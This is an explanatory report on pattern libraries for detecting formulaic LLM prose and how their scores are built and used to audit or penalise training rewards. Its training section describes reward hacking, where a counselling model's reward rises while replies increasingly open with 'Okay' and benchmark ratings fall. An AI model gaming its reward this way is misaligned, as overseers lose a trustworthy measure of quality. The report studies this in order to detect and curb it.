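# Pattern libraries for detecting low-quality generated text, and their use in checking and shaping training rewards

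## What is a pattern library, and what can it detect?

A pattern library is a list of words, phrases, sentence structures or descriptions of behaviour, with a way to check whether a text contains each one. Programmers, researchers and Wikipedia editors have compiled these lists for text written by large language models, because the models repeat certain expressions far more often than people do and tend to pad their answers. Writers use the lists to find passages to revise in their drafts. Developers also use them in training, where a model learning to raise its score may pick up a habit that scores well instead of writing better.

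The following paragraph is invented, but a model asked for advice on beekeeping might well produce something like it. The italics mark what a typical library would detect.

> *It's worth noting* that location plays a *crucial* role in beekeeping. A hive is *not just a box, but a living community*. *In other words*, a hive is far more than a simple container. A healthy colony can hold two million bees, and new beekeepers should choose the approach that best suits their needs.

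"Crucial" is a stock word and "it's worth noting" a stock phrase. The second sentence has the shape "not just X, but Y", and the third repeats it after the cue "in other words". *Slop Guard* (Tramel, 2026), which describes a small program that checks prose against rules, lists all four patterns. The last sentence is the worst, but it matches no pattern. Its figure is far too high, since a honeybee colony numbers in the tens of thousands, and its advice is no use to a beginner. String matching can't detect either fault, because that takes knowledge of bees and some idea of what a beginner wants to know.

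### Authorship, patterns and quality

The popular name for such prose is slop. According to Merriam-Webster's *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), the word meant soft mud in the 1700s, food waste in the 1800s, and later anything of little value. In May 2024 a social media post predicted that it would become the term for unwanted AI content, as "spam" had for unwanted email. Willison (2024), in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content*, took up the idea and applied the word to material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it". At the end of 2025, Merriam-Webster defined it as low-quality digital content made with AI, usually in quantity.

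That definition covers both who made a text and how good it is. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) use the word more narrowly, for the repeated words and phrases by which readers recognise a model's output. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025) built a taxonomy of slop from experts' definitions. They observe that human-written text can strike people as slop, and that some machine-written text does not. Because a pattern library has only the text to work on, a suitable definition of slop for it is text that readers find generic, padded or formulaic, whoever or whatever wrote it.

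"Detect" can refer to three separate questions: whether a machine wrote the text, whether the text contains overused patterns, and whether the text is bad. A few cases show why an answer to one doesn't settle the others, though they are easy to confuse.

A good text that a human wrote without a language model can still contain many pattern matches. Tramel's program rates a 1986 lecture by the mathematician Richard Hamming at 39 out of 100, in a band labelled "heavy". Tramel admires the lecture and says any checker that flags it "is broken".

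Tramel also wrote a blog post with the help of an AI agent, and the program's first version gave it a perfect 100. A reader then complained that the post was repetitive. It kept using contrasts such as "keywords, not questions" and short verdicts such as "Useful, but incremental." The list did not yet include either habit, and a clean result means only that the text contains nothing on the list.

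Text can also be bad without containing any overused pattern. One news article that Shaib and colleagues gave to professional editors quotes Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, comparing climate change to steroids for the weather. Oppenheimer is real, but the attribution is false. Every editor marked the passage, though its wording shows no sign of the error. Willison's own example of slop, an AI-generated travel guide that listed the Ottawa Food Bank as a must-see sight, is also of this type.

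Detectors such as DetectGPT and Binoculars estimate how likely it is that a machine produced a text. Shaib and colleagues cite a reported score of 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking. Given one machine text and one human text at random, a detector with that score rates the machine text as more machine-like 95% of the time. Pattern libraries, by contrast, neither detect authorship nor measure writing quality. *SlopScoreTool* (2026), a prose checker, comes with a notice stating both limits.

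Patterns give some evidence of authorship, but only through how often they appear. A tell is a pattern that a given model uses much more often than human writers do. Paech and colleagues found that sentences of the form "It's not X, it's Y" were 6.3 times as common in the output of some models as in human writing. People still write such sentences, so a single one is weak evidence about who wrote a particular page.

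### Four kinds of entry

The simplest entry is a word or phrase, which a program finds by searching for the exact string. Tramel's original list had about 80 words ("delve", "seamless", "tapestry") and about 50 phrases ("let's dive in"). These entries take almost no compute to check, and anyone can see why a text matched. But an entry for "delve" will not find "delving" unless somebody adds a rule for it, and Paech and colleagues cite an earlier benchmark in which models evaded word bans by using small spelling changes or related word forms.

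A regular expression is a formula for matching text in which some characters stand for themselves and others for a whole class of characters. Tramel's formula for the contrast that the reader complained about is `\b(\w+), not (\w+)\b`. Here `\w+` stands for any unbroken run of letters or digits and `\b` for the edge of a word, while the comma, the spaces and the word "not" stand for themselves. The formula matches both "keywords, not questions" and "terms, not questions". It also matches "Tuesday, not Monday" in a message about a meeting, where the contrast is the point of the sentence, and it misses "search for keywords instead of questions", which makes the same contrast in other words.

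Some habits have no fixed wording and appear only over a longer stretch of text. To detect them, a library needs a document statistic, which is a number computed from the whole text. Tramel's rhythm rule computes the coefficient of variation of sentence length, which is the standard deviation of the lengths divided by their mean. It flags a text of five or more sentences when this coefficient is below 0.3. Sentences of 14, 15, 16, 15 and 15 words have a coefficient under 0.05, while sentences of 4, 31, 12, 22 and 6 words have the same mean but a coefficient of about 0.7. Tramel gives no source for the threshold, which seems to have been chosen by ear. Another of the program's rules flags more than one em dash per 150 words.

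Small errors in preparing the text can stop such rules from working. Tramel's first program did not split sentences correctly after a closing quotation mark, so it joined "Useful, but incremental." to the previous sentence. The rule for short, clipped sentences missed it until Tramel fixed the splitter.

The remaining kind of entry describes a behaviour in ordinary words, and a second language model, the judge, looks for it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to reply as a clinical counsellor. One of its entries describes a reply that spends three or more sentences restating and elaborating on the client's words before asking a question. No string or formula could express this, since the words differ with every client. The judge reads the reply in its conversation and answers yes or no. Given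 a suitable description, a judge could flag the restatement in the beekeeping paragraph even if it lacked the phrase "in other words", and perhaps the empty advice as well.

Tramel decided against using a judge. Each check would need a call to a model, which takes time and costs money, and the same text can get different scores from one call to the next. Tramel also found it "a little circular" to have a model judge the habits of models. The program has grown but still uses no judge. The current release of *slop-guard* has 23 configurable rules, which draw on more than 200 individual checks for fixed wording or structure.

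Whichever kind of entry a library uses, a check normally covers one text at a time, so it can miss the many habits that become a nuisance only across hundreds of texts. Baldo and colleagues give the example of a reply that starts with "Okay", which is harmless once but a fault when most replies do it. A developer who can count such openings over thousands of replies has reason to object, even though a user who reads a single reply does not.

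### How a reward trains a model

Some of these habits come from training itself. When developers want better answers to open-ended requests, they often begin by building a reward model, which is a model trained on preference judgements to give a response a score. The raw material is a large set of comparisons, each with a prompt, a preferred response and a rejected one. Baldo and colleagues use the common Bradley–Terry formula, which turns the two scores into a probability:

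P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the reward model so that its scores make the recorded preferences as probable as possible. The result is a stand-in for human judgement, which Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls a proxy objective.

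The developers then train the policy, the model they want to improve. At each training step, the policy writes several responses, called rollouts, to each prompt in a batch, and the reward model scores them all. Baldo and colleagues ran 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 rollouts per prompt, or 512 rollouts per step.

Some prompts are easier than others, so Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used training method, compares each rollout only with the others for the same prompt. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward. If four rollouts score 2, 1, 1 and 0, the mean is 1 and the advantages are +1, 0, 0 and −1. The update makes the policy more likely to write the response with the positive advantage and less likely to write the one with the negative advantage. The original version of GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards,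 a step that Baldo and colleagues leave out. When all the rollouts in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that group, a weakness that *RePO* (2025) points out.

The advantage applies to the whole response, so if the best of 16 counselling replies happens to open with "Okay", the update makes that opening more likely along with whatever made the reply good. A single coincidence like this would average out over training, but if the reward model consistently scores such replies slightly higher, the effect accumulates from step to step. This is reward hacking, in which the policy's reward rises while the quality that the developers meant to measure stays the same or gets worse.

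When Baldo and colleagues trained their counsellor on the reward model alone, the reward rose throughout, while the share of replies that opened with "Okay" went from almost none to about 60%. The counsellor's score on MindEval, a separate benchmark in which a language model rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, climbed to 3.69 and then fell to 3.37 by the last step. Two other judging models rated the same conversations and also found an early peak and a decline. All of these ratings come from language models, not from patients or psychologists.

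### Where a pattern score can enter

Developers in this position need a reward-integrity signal, a measurement besides the reward itself that helps to tell whether a rising reward reflects rising quality. The phrase is descriptive and not an established term, though similar ones have appeared. Ghosh (2026), in *Signed RL Environments*, uses "reward integrity" for agents that run commands on a computer, to mean that an agent is rewarded only for what it did, as shown by evidence it cannot write itself. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes "reward-integrity judges" that check whether a successful piece of code exploited gaps in the tests. Neither use concerns prose style. For prose, the signal can be a falling benchmark score or the count of a tell that rises with the reward. The count is much easier to obtain but is weaker evidence, since it shows that the style is changing,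 not whether readers mind.

Developers can use a pattern score at several stages of building a model. The earliest is preparing the training data, when they can remove examples with many matches.

Blocking happens later, while a finished model writes. Paech and colleagues built a sampler that scans the text after every token, the word or word fragment a model adds at each step. When a banned pattern appears, the sampler goes back to the token where the pattern began, lowers that token's probability and draws a new token. The strength of the ban is adjustable, so "tapestry" can still appear when a user asks for an essay about tapestries. The method handles more than 8,000 patterns and leaves the model unchanged, but frequent backtracking cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%.

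The score can also be used as a penalty, which is subtracted from the reward when a response shows a listed pattern. Tramel suggests using the program's score this way, alongside a reward for completing the task. Baldo and colleagues subtract 0.5 for each listed behaviour that the judge finds. In the group of four rollouts above, if the response that scored 2 shows three such behaviours and the others show none, its reward drops to 0.5, the group's mean drops to 0.625, and its advantage changes from +1 to −0.125. The update now steers the policy away from that response. If all four responses had shown the same three behaviours, each reward and the mean would have fallen by 1.5, and the advantages would not have changed. With GRPO, a penalty therefore has an effect only when some responses to a prompt show the habit and others don't.

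An audit examines a reward without changing it. The developer compares responses to the same prompts and checks whether those with a pattern score higher or lower than those without it. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company used such a comparison to trace an increase in goblin metaphors to one reward. The company then removed that reward and filtered out training data containing creature words.

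Finally, developers can use a pattern score as a held-out measure, which they track during training but never use to update the policy. This conflicts with using the same score as a penalty. A penalty directly rewards the policy for lowering the count, which may fall because the prose improves or because the policy moves to habits that the list omits, and developers cannot tell which from the count alone.

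## How are overused patterns found by counting?

A pattern score is only as good as the list of patterns it uses. To build the list by counting, a developer collects large samples of the model's writing and of human writing, then looks for words and phrases that are far more common in the model's. Someone who reads a lot of model output could instead write down the phrases that grate, but this is less systematic, and they would overlook some habits and exaggerate others.

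### Profiling a model's fiction

Paech and colleagues automated this process for creative writing. They gave each model story prompts from Reddit and collected 2,000 responses. For gemma-3-12b, a small open-weight model from Google, their settings specify 1,000 words for each prompt and add a standing instruction, "You are an uncensored writer."

A program then counts single words, bigrams (two words in a row) and trigrams (three in a row). Before it forms the bigrams and trigrams, it deletes stopwords, which are very common words such as "the", "her" and "against". "Her heart hammered against her ribs" and "my heart hammered against my ribs" both become "heart hammered ribs", so they count as the same trigram.

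For each pattern p, the program computes the frequency ratio:

ρ(p) = f_LLM(p) / f_human(p)

Here f_LLM(p) is the pattern's rate in the model's text and f_human(p) is its rate in the human baseline. If a model writes a phrase 60 times per million words and people write it 3 times per million, the ratio is 20.

For single words, Paech and colleagues take the baseline from wordfreq, a Python library that gives word frequencies in general language, drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, film subtitles and news. For bigrams and trigrams, they use a collection of stories from Reddit and out-of-copyright books from Project Gutenberg.

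In gemma-3-12b's stories, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in human text, "unsettlingly" was 3,833 times as frequent, and "stammered" was 2,043 times as frequent. The trigram "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent, and "voice trembling slightly" was 731 times as frequent. These figures are ratios, not counts. A count of 85,513 for "Elara" would mean that the name appeared more than 40 times in the average story.

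Paech and colleagues use such rankings to compile a "slop fingerprint" for each model, which lists its 120 most overused words, 40 bigrams and 40 trigrams. A pattern qualifies only if it occurs in responses to at least three different prompts. Otherwise, a hero's odd name repeated throughout one long story could make the list.

### Why rare patterns get the largest ratios

If gemma wrote "Elara" once in every 1,000 words, a ratio of 85,513 would mean that people write it about once in 86 million words. Some of those few human uses may not be a character's name, because Elara is also a moon of Jupiter. If the baseline contained the word twice as often, the ratio would drop to about 43,000, even though gemma's stories would be the same. If the baseline did not contain it at all, calculating the ratio would require dividing by zero.

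Political scientists ran into this problem long before it came up in work on language models. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that best separated Democratic from Republican speeches about abortion in the US Senate in 1999 and 2000. The odds of a Republican using some form of "baby" were 5.4 times those of a Democrat, which fits what is known of the debate, but the ratio for "April" was 7.4, which doesn't. Words that only one party had used got infinite ratios, so "bankruptcy" came out as the most Democratic word. When Monroe and colleagues dropped every word with a zero count, the most Democratic word became "treaty".

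A common repair is to add a small amount, such as 0.5, to every count. This removes the infinities but still leaves obscure words at the top. Another is to require a minimum count, but Monroe and colleagues think this removes the worst cases without solving the problem. Their example is a *Freakonomics* list of the baby names that best signal educated parents. A name had to occur at least ten times to be included, and the top two, Lucienne and Dov, probably occurred only about ten times.

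They recommend looking at how certain a difference is as well as how large. An invented example shows what this does to a ranking. A model and a group of human writers have each produced a million words of fiction, with these counts:

| Word | Model count | Human count | Raw ratio | Ratio after adding 0.5 to each count | z-score with a prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| obsidian | 5 | 0 | infinite | 11 | 1.6 |
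| flickered | 300 | 30 | 10 | 9.9 | 12 |
| voice | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 | 2.0 | 16 |

The last column starts from a prior, which works like a piece of imaginary text added to both sides before the comparison. Here it is 200,000 words long and contains each word at its average rate across the two collections. It therefore adds 0.5 occurrences of "obsidian" to each side, 33 of "flickered" and 300 of "voice". The log-odds ratio is then:

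δ = ln[(y_m + a) / (n_m + a₀ − y_m − a)] − ln[(y_h + a) / (n_h + a₀ − y_h − a)]

In this formula y_m and y_h are the word's counts in the model's and the human text, n_m and n_h are the lengths of the two texts, a is the number of imaginary occurrences of the word, and a₀ is the length of the imaginary text. For a word that makes up only a tiny part of each text, δ is almost the same as the logarithm of the ratio between the two adjusted counts. Its variance is roughly:

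1 / (y_m + a) + 1 / (y_h + a)

Dividing δ by the square root of this variance gives the z-score, the number of standard errors by which the two rates differ. For "obsidian" the adjusted counts are 5.5 and 0.5, so δ is about 2.4. The variance is 0.18 + 2 = 2.18, and its square root is 1.48. The z-score is therefore 1.6, which is below 1.96, the conventional cutoff for a difference that chance would rarely produce. "Flickered" has a smaller δ of 1.67, but its standard error is only 0.14, so its z-score is about 12.

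Ranking by z-score reverses the order of the raw ratios. "Voice" comes first because it occurs so often that chance is a very poor explanation of the difference. But it is an ordinary word in stories, and few readers would object to a model that used it twice as often as people do. The word a developer would want on the list is "flickered", and finding it takes both a z-score high enough to rule out chance and a ratio high enough to count as overuse.

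In the Senate speeches, z-scores computed with little prior information still ranked "the", "of" and "not" too high. A prior based on Senate speeches about many topics replaced several of these words in the Republican list with "alive", "infant" and "brutal". Monroe and colleagues admit that this doesn't determine where the list should end. At a cutoff of 1.96, about 500 of 20,000 words that a model and people use equally often would be wrongly flagged as overused by the model. A Laplace prior produces a short list by setting most differences to exactly zero, but it takes much more computation.

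The formula also assumes that each word is chosen independently. But a story whose heroine is called Elara will repeat the name dozens of times, which makes the evidence that the name is overused look stronger than it is. Counting the stories that contain a word, instead of its occurrences, avoids most of this problem.

Paech and colleagues keep their ratios and set a quota for patterns that never appear in the human data. Their published settings for a list of 2,000 banned patterns reserve 80 of the 1,000 single-word places for such patterns, along with 200 of the 500 places for bigrams and 200 of the 500 for trigrams. Whether a pattern counts as absent depends on what the baseline contains. A stock phrase from romance novels, for example, could be missing from a baseline of web text alone. Ai2, a research institute, has used both books and web text, collecting expressions that occur in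 at most five volumes of Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web.

### When a high ratio is noticeable

A word can have a high ratio of model use to human use and still be too rare in the model's text to irritate most readers. If people wrote "unsettlingly" once in 100 million words, gemma's ratio of 3,833 would mean that it used the word about 38 times per million words, or once in every 26 stories of 1,000 words.

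Mistral-small-3.1, another open-weight model, repeats some phrases so often that anybody who read three or four of its stories would probably notice. In its responses to just 96 prompts, Paech and colleagues counted 102 occurrences of the trigram "eyes never leaving" and 62 of "voice barely whisper", which is "voice barely above a whisper" without its stopwords. Conspicuous habits can also have modest ratios, such as the 6.3 for "It's not X, it's Y".

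An older method studies published papers instead of text generated for the purpose. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compared the share of 2024 abstracts that contained each word with the share expected from 2021 and 2022, using both the ratio and the difference between the two. The ratio highlighted rare words such as "delves", which appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected, while the difference highlighted common words such as "potential", which appeared in an extra 5.2% of all abstracts.

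A pattern library should therefore list each pattern's rate in the model's text alongside the ratio. A rare word with a very high ratio may help to identify the model, but removing it would change very little of what people read.

### Matching the topics

Even a reliable difference can come from the subject matter. If a developer compared a model's gardening articles with newspapers, "soil" and "seedlings" would have high ratios even if the model didn't overuse them. A parallel corpus addresses this by pairing each human text with a machine-written counterpart. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024) built two such corpora from 12,000 human texts to compare grammar and rhetoric.

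A larger one comes from Graphite, a digital marketing agency. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 generated articles on the same topics, 10,000 from each of nine models. An October update (Graphite, 2026) added a tenth model, Claude Opus 5.5, and used 9,974 of the topics. The human articles predate ChatGPT, so the baseline excludes the output of later chatbots. A pattern counts as a tell if it meets a minimum frequency and occurs at least twice as often in a model's articles as in the human ones, after adjusting for the amount of text.

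When the topic is soil, both sets of articles use the word "soil", so its ratio should stay near 1. The remaining differences mostly reflect how the articles are written. In Opus 5.5's articles, "this matters" had a ratio of 116 and "adds another layer" had a ratio of 27.

Graphite also counts frames, which are sequences with a gap of up to three words. The frame "why _ matters", with a ratio of 92, would match both "why drainage matters" and "why the right soil matters". A program can find frames by counting, whereas a regular expression could match the same phrases only after somebody had thought of the pattern.

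Removing stopwords can hide overused frames. "Is more than a _ it" has a ratio of 98 in Opus 5.5's articles and "not only about" has a ratio of 13, but both consist entirely of the small words that Paech and colleagues delete before forming trigrams. They had to write regular expressions by hand to measure "It's not X, it's Y". Monroe and colleagues made a similar objection to stopword lists in 2008, because such a list would delete "her", which carries meaning in a debate about abortion.

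In Graphite's published comparison, a word or phrase must appear in at least 250 articles from one source, and a frame in at least 120, a much stricter minimum than the ten babies in *Freakonomics*. Suppose a phrase appears once each in 250 of a model's articles and 125 of the human ones, just meeting both the minimum and the twofold rule. If the two sets of articles are equally long, the difference is still more than six standard errors. It is therefore unlikely that many patterns are on the list by chance.

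The exact size of a large ratio is less reliable. A phrase found in 250 model articles and one human article has a ratio of 250, but if it appeared in one more human article, the ratio would fall to 125. Patterns that never occur in the human articles have no finite ratio, and Druck leaves them out of the comparison, although some may be the most distinctive.

Matching by topic leaves other differences between the human and model articles. The human writers worked years earlier, for many publications and presumably under many briefs. According to *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), the models all received one fixed prompt, which did not ask them to imitate human authors or avoid known tells. Druck finds the human articles more personable and informal. Both the models and the prompt may contribute to that gap, since a request for a chatty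 column would presumably have produced more informal prose.

Graphite sells search-marketing services, so it has a commercial interest in how people and search engines treat AI-written articles. It publishes the articles and its data on the tells, so anyone can recount them with different thresholds. Druck told Franzen that the study does not assess whether writing closer to the human articles is better.

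### Lists that editors compile by reading

Wikipedia's editors built their list without such a corpus. Volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup have been tracking machine-written material in the encyclopaedia since late 2023, according to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors*. Their advice page, *Signs of AI writing*, describes what they have found, with real examples from articles and drafts. The page describes these patterns as "observed over many thousands of instances of AI-generated text", as quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025).

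Many of the entries describe habits with no fixed wording. Digital Watch's *Wikipedia publishes guide to spot AI-generated entries* mentions overblown symbolism, a promotional tone and lists of three. DeFAANGed's *Wikipedia on how to spot AI-generated writing* quotes at length from an entry on inflated importance. A model may write that a town's growth "solidified its role as a regional hub", or that the origin of its name reflects an enduring legacy. It may also write that a subject is minor and then explain why it matters anyway.

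A program that counts trigrams might find "an enduring legacy", but it would not detect the same habit in a sentence that presents a village's census figures as proof of its resilience. An editor can recognize the habit in both and describe it, and a judging model could use that description to look for it elsewhere.

Unlike counting, the editors' method doesn't measure how often patterns appear in human writing, so editors can't say how many times more often a model inflates a subject's importance than a human contributor does. Editors also presumably look hardest at passages that already seem suspicious, which makes them less likely to learn the habits of machine text that reads smoothly. The guide warns that people write this way too, and it advises editors to look for several signs together before concluding that a chatbot wrote an article.

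Some entries reflect the needs of an encyclopaedia, such as the one on promotional tone, which is a fault in a Wikipedia article but expected in an advertisement. The guide says that some signs, particularly those involving punctuation and formatting, may not apply outside Wikipedia.

A developer can combine the two approaches by letting readers propose a habit and then counting it in matched texts. A program can count habits that have a recognisable form. For other habits, a judge has to read both the model's texts and the human ones.

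### Choosing what goes on the list

The baseline matters most for words that are more common in one genre than in others. The ratio of 2,043 for "stammered" compares gemma's output with general language, but novelists use the word far more than journalists do. If novelists used it 20 times as often as people in general, gemma's ratio against fiction would be only about 100. That would still be large, but most of the original figure would have come from gemma writing stories.

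Paech and colleagues warn that the method is domain-specific. A list derived from stories will contain phrases about racing hearts and lowered voices, and will be of little use for checking a quarterly report. Their program can profile other kinds of writing if the developer supplies different prompts, though the human baseline should change to match.

Within a genre, the habits that appear in a model's output depend on the prompts. A model has more room to pad when asked for 1,000 words than for 100, and the way it closes letters can be seen only if some prompts ask for letters. A developer checking customer support replies would do better to sample answers to real support questions than answers to prompts from Reddit.

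The length of the list depends on the thresholds. Graphite finds 2,548 tells in Opus 5.5 with its twofold rule and minimum counts. A tenfold rule would keep "dependable" (23 times the human rate) and "steady" (11) from its examples of evaluative adjectives, but drop "thoughtful" (9) and "meaningful" (8). The data don't determine which threshold is right. A longer list catches more habits but also rules out more good words.

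Developers can keep a whitelist of strings that the program must never add to the pattern list, however high their ratios. Paech and colleagues allow for a whitelist and recommend that a person review any pattern list before it is used, partly because automatic suppression could remove features of legitimate dialects and minority styles.

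## How do matches become a quality score?

Once a developer has a list of patterns, a program can report every match in a text. But suppose one draft contains four listed words, and another contains two stock phrases and a contrast. To say which is worse, somebody has to decide how much each match should count and how much the length of the draft should matter. Tramel's program, slop-guard, is a good example of these decisions because its first scoring formula failed, and Tramel published both the failure and the repair.

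### Subtracting points from 100

The first version deducted 2 points for every listed word ("robust", "leverage", "paradigm") and 3 for every listed phrase ("you might be wondering", "the key takeaway"). Structural rules matched six or more bullet points in a row, groups of three in the form "X, Y, and Z", and three or more bold claims that were each followed by a paragraph of explanation. Tone rules covered false suspense ("then something interesting happened"), eager openings ("certainly!") and claims without a source ("studies show"). The program also had the rules for sentence rhythm and em dashes described earlier.

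Tramel does not explain the choice of 2 and 3 points. Perhaps a phrase carries a larger penalty than a single word because a careful writer has fewer good reasons to use "let's dive in" than "robust", which is a technical term in statistics.

The program added up the penalties and subtracted the total from 100, with a minimum score of 0. Texts above 80 counted as clean and texts below 40 as heavy. Ten listed words were therefore enough to stop a text from counting as clean, whether it had 300 words or 3,000.

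This version gave a perfect 100 to the blog post that a reader found repetitive. It mainly matched particular words and phrases, but the post's repetition was in its sentence structure. "Keywords, not questions" is ordinary English, and it becomes tiresome only when the next few paragraphs repeat the construction. The reader also objected to how often the post followed a claim with a colon and an elaboration.

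Adding the missing patterns to the list would not have fixed this. Under the current settings listed on slop-guard's *Contrast Pair* documentation page, each contrast lowers the score by 1 point, so three would have taken the post from 100 to 97. Tramel found that the old formula scored nearly everything between 90 and 100, however bad the text was.

Tramel therefore changed both the rules and the formula. One new rule matches contrasts, and another matches clipped verdicts, meaning sentences of six words or fewer that contain a comma followed by "but", "yet", "and", "not" or "or".

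### Points per thousand words

The revised formula measures how densely the matches are packed:

density = weighted sum of the costs / (number of words / 1,000)

score = 100 × e^(−0.04 × density)

The weighted sum is the total of all the costs, after a surcharge on certain repeated patterns. For listed words and phrases there is no surcharge, so a text with five listed words and two listed phrases costs 5 × 2 + 2 × 3 = 16 points. If the text is 500 words long, its density is 16 / 0.5 = 32, and its score is 100 × e^(−1.28), or about 28. In longer texts the same seven matches cost much less:

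| Length of text | Points per 1,000 words | Old score | Revised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 32 | 84 | 28 |
| 1,000 words | 16 | 84 | 53 |
| 2,000 words | 8 | 84 | 73 |

The old formula rated all three texts as clean. The revised formula better matches what a reader would notice, since seven stock expressions stand out more on one page than spread over four.

Every additional 17 points per 1,000 words halves the score. The clean band now starts at 80, which allows about 5.6 points per 1,000 words. A 1,000-word article with two listed words scores 85 and passes, while one with three scores 79 and falls in the band Tramel labels "light". Tramel advises publishing above 80, taking a second look between 60 and 79, and revising anything lower.

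Very short texts get extreme scores. Tramel shows the output for a 49-word sample with "seamless", "delve" and one "It's not just a tool. It's" construction. Those three matches carry a total penalty of 7 points, or 143 per 1,000 words, which gives a score of 0. The program doesn't analyze texts of fewer than ten words and gives them 100. slop-guard's *Slop Word*, the documentation page for the word rule, gives "This is a crucial, groundbreaking paradigm for modern teams" as an example of a match. Submitted alone, that sentence would get 100 because it has only nine words.

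To set the formula's constants, Tramel collected seven essays by well-known technical writers, all published before 2020. Tramel wanted the essays to score above 80 and the repetitive blog post to score about 50. Under the revised formula, most of the essays passed, the post scored 45, and an unedited ChatGPT article that was more than 40% bullet points scored 12.

The scale therefore depends on a handful of texts and one person's judgment of where they should fall, with no ratings from a panel of readers. The score is better suited to ranking drafts for revision than to measuring reader satisfaction. A score of 73 does not mean that 73% of readers would be satisfied, and a ten-point gap may not matter equally to a reader at the top and bottom of the scale.

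### Padding raises the score

Dividing by length lets padding raise the score, even though padding is one of the things readers call slop. In the table above, the 500-word text gains 25 points if its writer adds another 500 words with no matches, even if those words are bad. For example, the beekeeping paragraph at the start of this report ended by advising beginners to choose the approach that best suits their needs. That advice matches no pattern and would count as clean text however often the writer rephrased it. Padded to about 2,870 words, the 500-word text would reach the clean band with all seven stock expressions still in it.

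Good editing can lower the score. If an editor cut 100 words of empty prose that matched no patterns from the 500-word text, the density would rise from 32 to 40. The score would drop from 28 to 20, at the edge of the worst band, even though the shorter text is better.

Under the old formula, clean words did not change the score, but a 3,000-word article would lose six times as many points as a 500-word article with the same rate of stock phrases. A single number can't easily avoid both problems, so slop-guard's output includes the raw total as well as the density. If a revision raises the score while the total stays at 16, the writer has only added words. A developer comparing rollouts of different lengths can check for this by recording the total and the word count next to each score.

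### Charging more for repetition

Tramel's other change was a surcharge for repeating a sentence shape. A text with one contrast, one listed word, one group of three, one excess dash and one hedge has five faults, but they are all different, and Tramel regards this as merely imperfect prose. A text with three contrasts and two clipped verdicts also has five, and reads as monotonous. The surcharge applies to contrasts, clipped verdicts and what Tramel calls setup-resolution, as in "This isn't X. It's Y." For each of these categories the program calculates:

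multiplier = 1 + 2.5 × (count − 1)

The multiplier is 1 for one contrast, 3.5 for two and 6 for three. How it enters the total is less clear, because Tramel's post describes it inconsistently. One sentence makes the weight of each match depend on how often its category appears, which would give each of the three contrasts six times the base penalty. The post then lists a separate multiplier for the first, second and third occurrence, which suggests adding 1, 3.5 and 6. Tramel also writes that three contrasts together get six times the penalty of one.

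The difference is large enough to matter. These are the scores for a 1,000-word text with three contrasts, at 1 point each, and no other matches:

| How the multiplier applies | Weighted sum | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Three contrasts cost six times as much as one | 6 | 79 |
| Each contrast has its own multiplier | 10.5 | 66 |
| All three contrasts get the latest multiplier | 18 | 49 |

Without any extra penalty, the text would score 89. The documentation for a later release mentions the multiplier but does not define it. A user can settle the question for any given release by checking a text with exactly three contrasts, since the program reports the total penalty before and after the multiplier.

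The surcharge also weakens the correction for length. Tramel writes that a 500-word text and a 3,000-word text with the same rate of violations get the same score. That is true for listed words and phrases, but the multiplier for contrasts depends on their count in the whole text. One contrast in 1,000 words gives a score of 96. Four in 4,000 words is the same rate, but the score falls to between 71 and 92, depending on how the multiplier applies.

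### EQ-Bench's slop score

EQ-Bench is a group of benchmarks for language models, maintained by Sam Paech, the first author of *Antislop*. Its slop score works on the same principle as Tramel's but runs the other way, so that 0 is best and 100 is worst. *SlopScoreTool*, which reproduced the method in July 2026, gives three components and their weights:

- the rate of listed words, 60%
- the rate of contrasts from the "not X, but Y" family, 25%
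- the rate of listed trigrams, 15%

The tool first converts each rate to a number between 0 and 1, using the range of rates on EQ-Bench's leaderboard with some padding at the ends. A rate at the bottom of this padded range becomes 0 and a rate at the top becomes 1. A text's score therefore depends on the rates of the models that were on the leaderboard when EQ-Bench set the range.

The tool's documentation includes an example passage of 180 words, whose rates correspond to four listed words, three contrasts and one listed trigram. The word rate converts to 0.481 and contributes 0.481 × 60 = 28.9 points. The contrasts and the trigram contribute their maximums of 25 and 15 points, for a total of 68.9. A single trigram is enough for all 15 points because one match in 180 words is a rate of 5.56 per 1,000. According to the documentation, scores are unstable below about 100 words, but this passage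 is well above that limit.

The two scores treat repetition differently. Slop-guard penalizes a fourth contrast more than the first. A fourth contrast in that passage would add no penalty to EQ-Bench's score, because the contrast component is already at its maximum. Under EQ-Bench's score, a text whose only fault is constant contrasts can't score worse than 25 out of 100.

slop-score's *Slop Score Analysis*, the instructions for another tool with the same three measures, gives some reference points: about 10 for human writing, about 20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the upper 40s for GPT-4o and the upper 70s for Gemini 2.5 Flash. All three models are old by now. The instructions include sample output for a text of 2,116 words, with rates that work out at seven listed words, about four contrasts and no listed trigrams. Its score is 6.26, better than the human reference point. If slop-guard's rule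 matched the same four contrasts, they alone would bring the text down to between 53 and 85, depending on the multiplier, so the text might be clean or might be two bands lower.

The programs can disagree in this way even when both count correctly, because their makers gave different weights to the same faults. EQ-Bench also took its lists and ranges from essays and creative writing by models, while Tramel had technical blog posts in mind. The documentation for *SlopScoreTool* warns that technical prose may get too good a score, and that words a subject requires can cause false matches.

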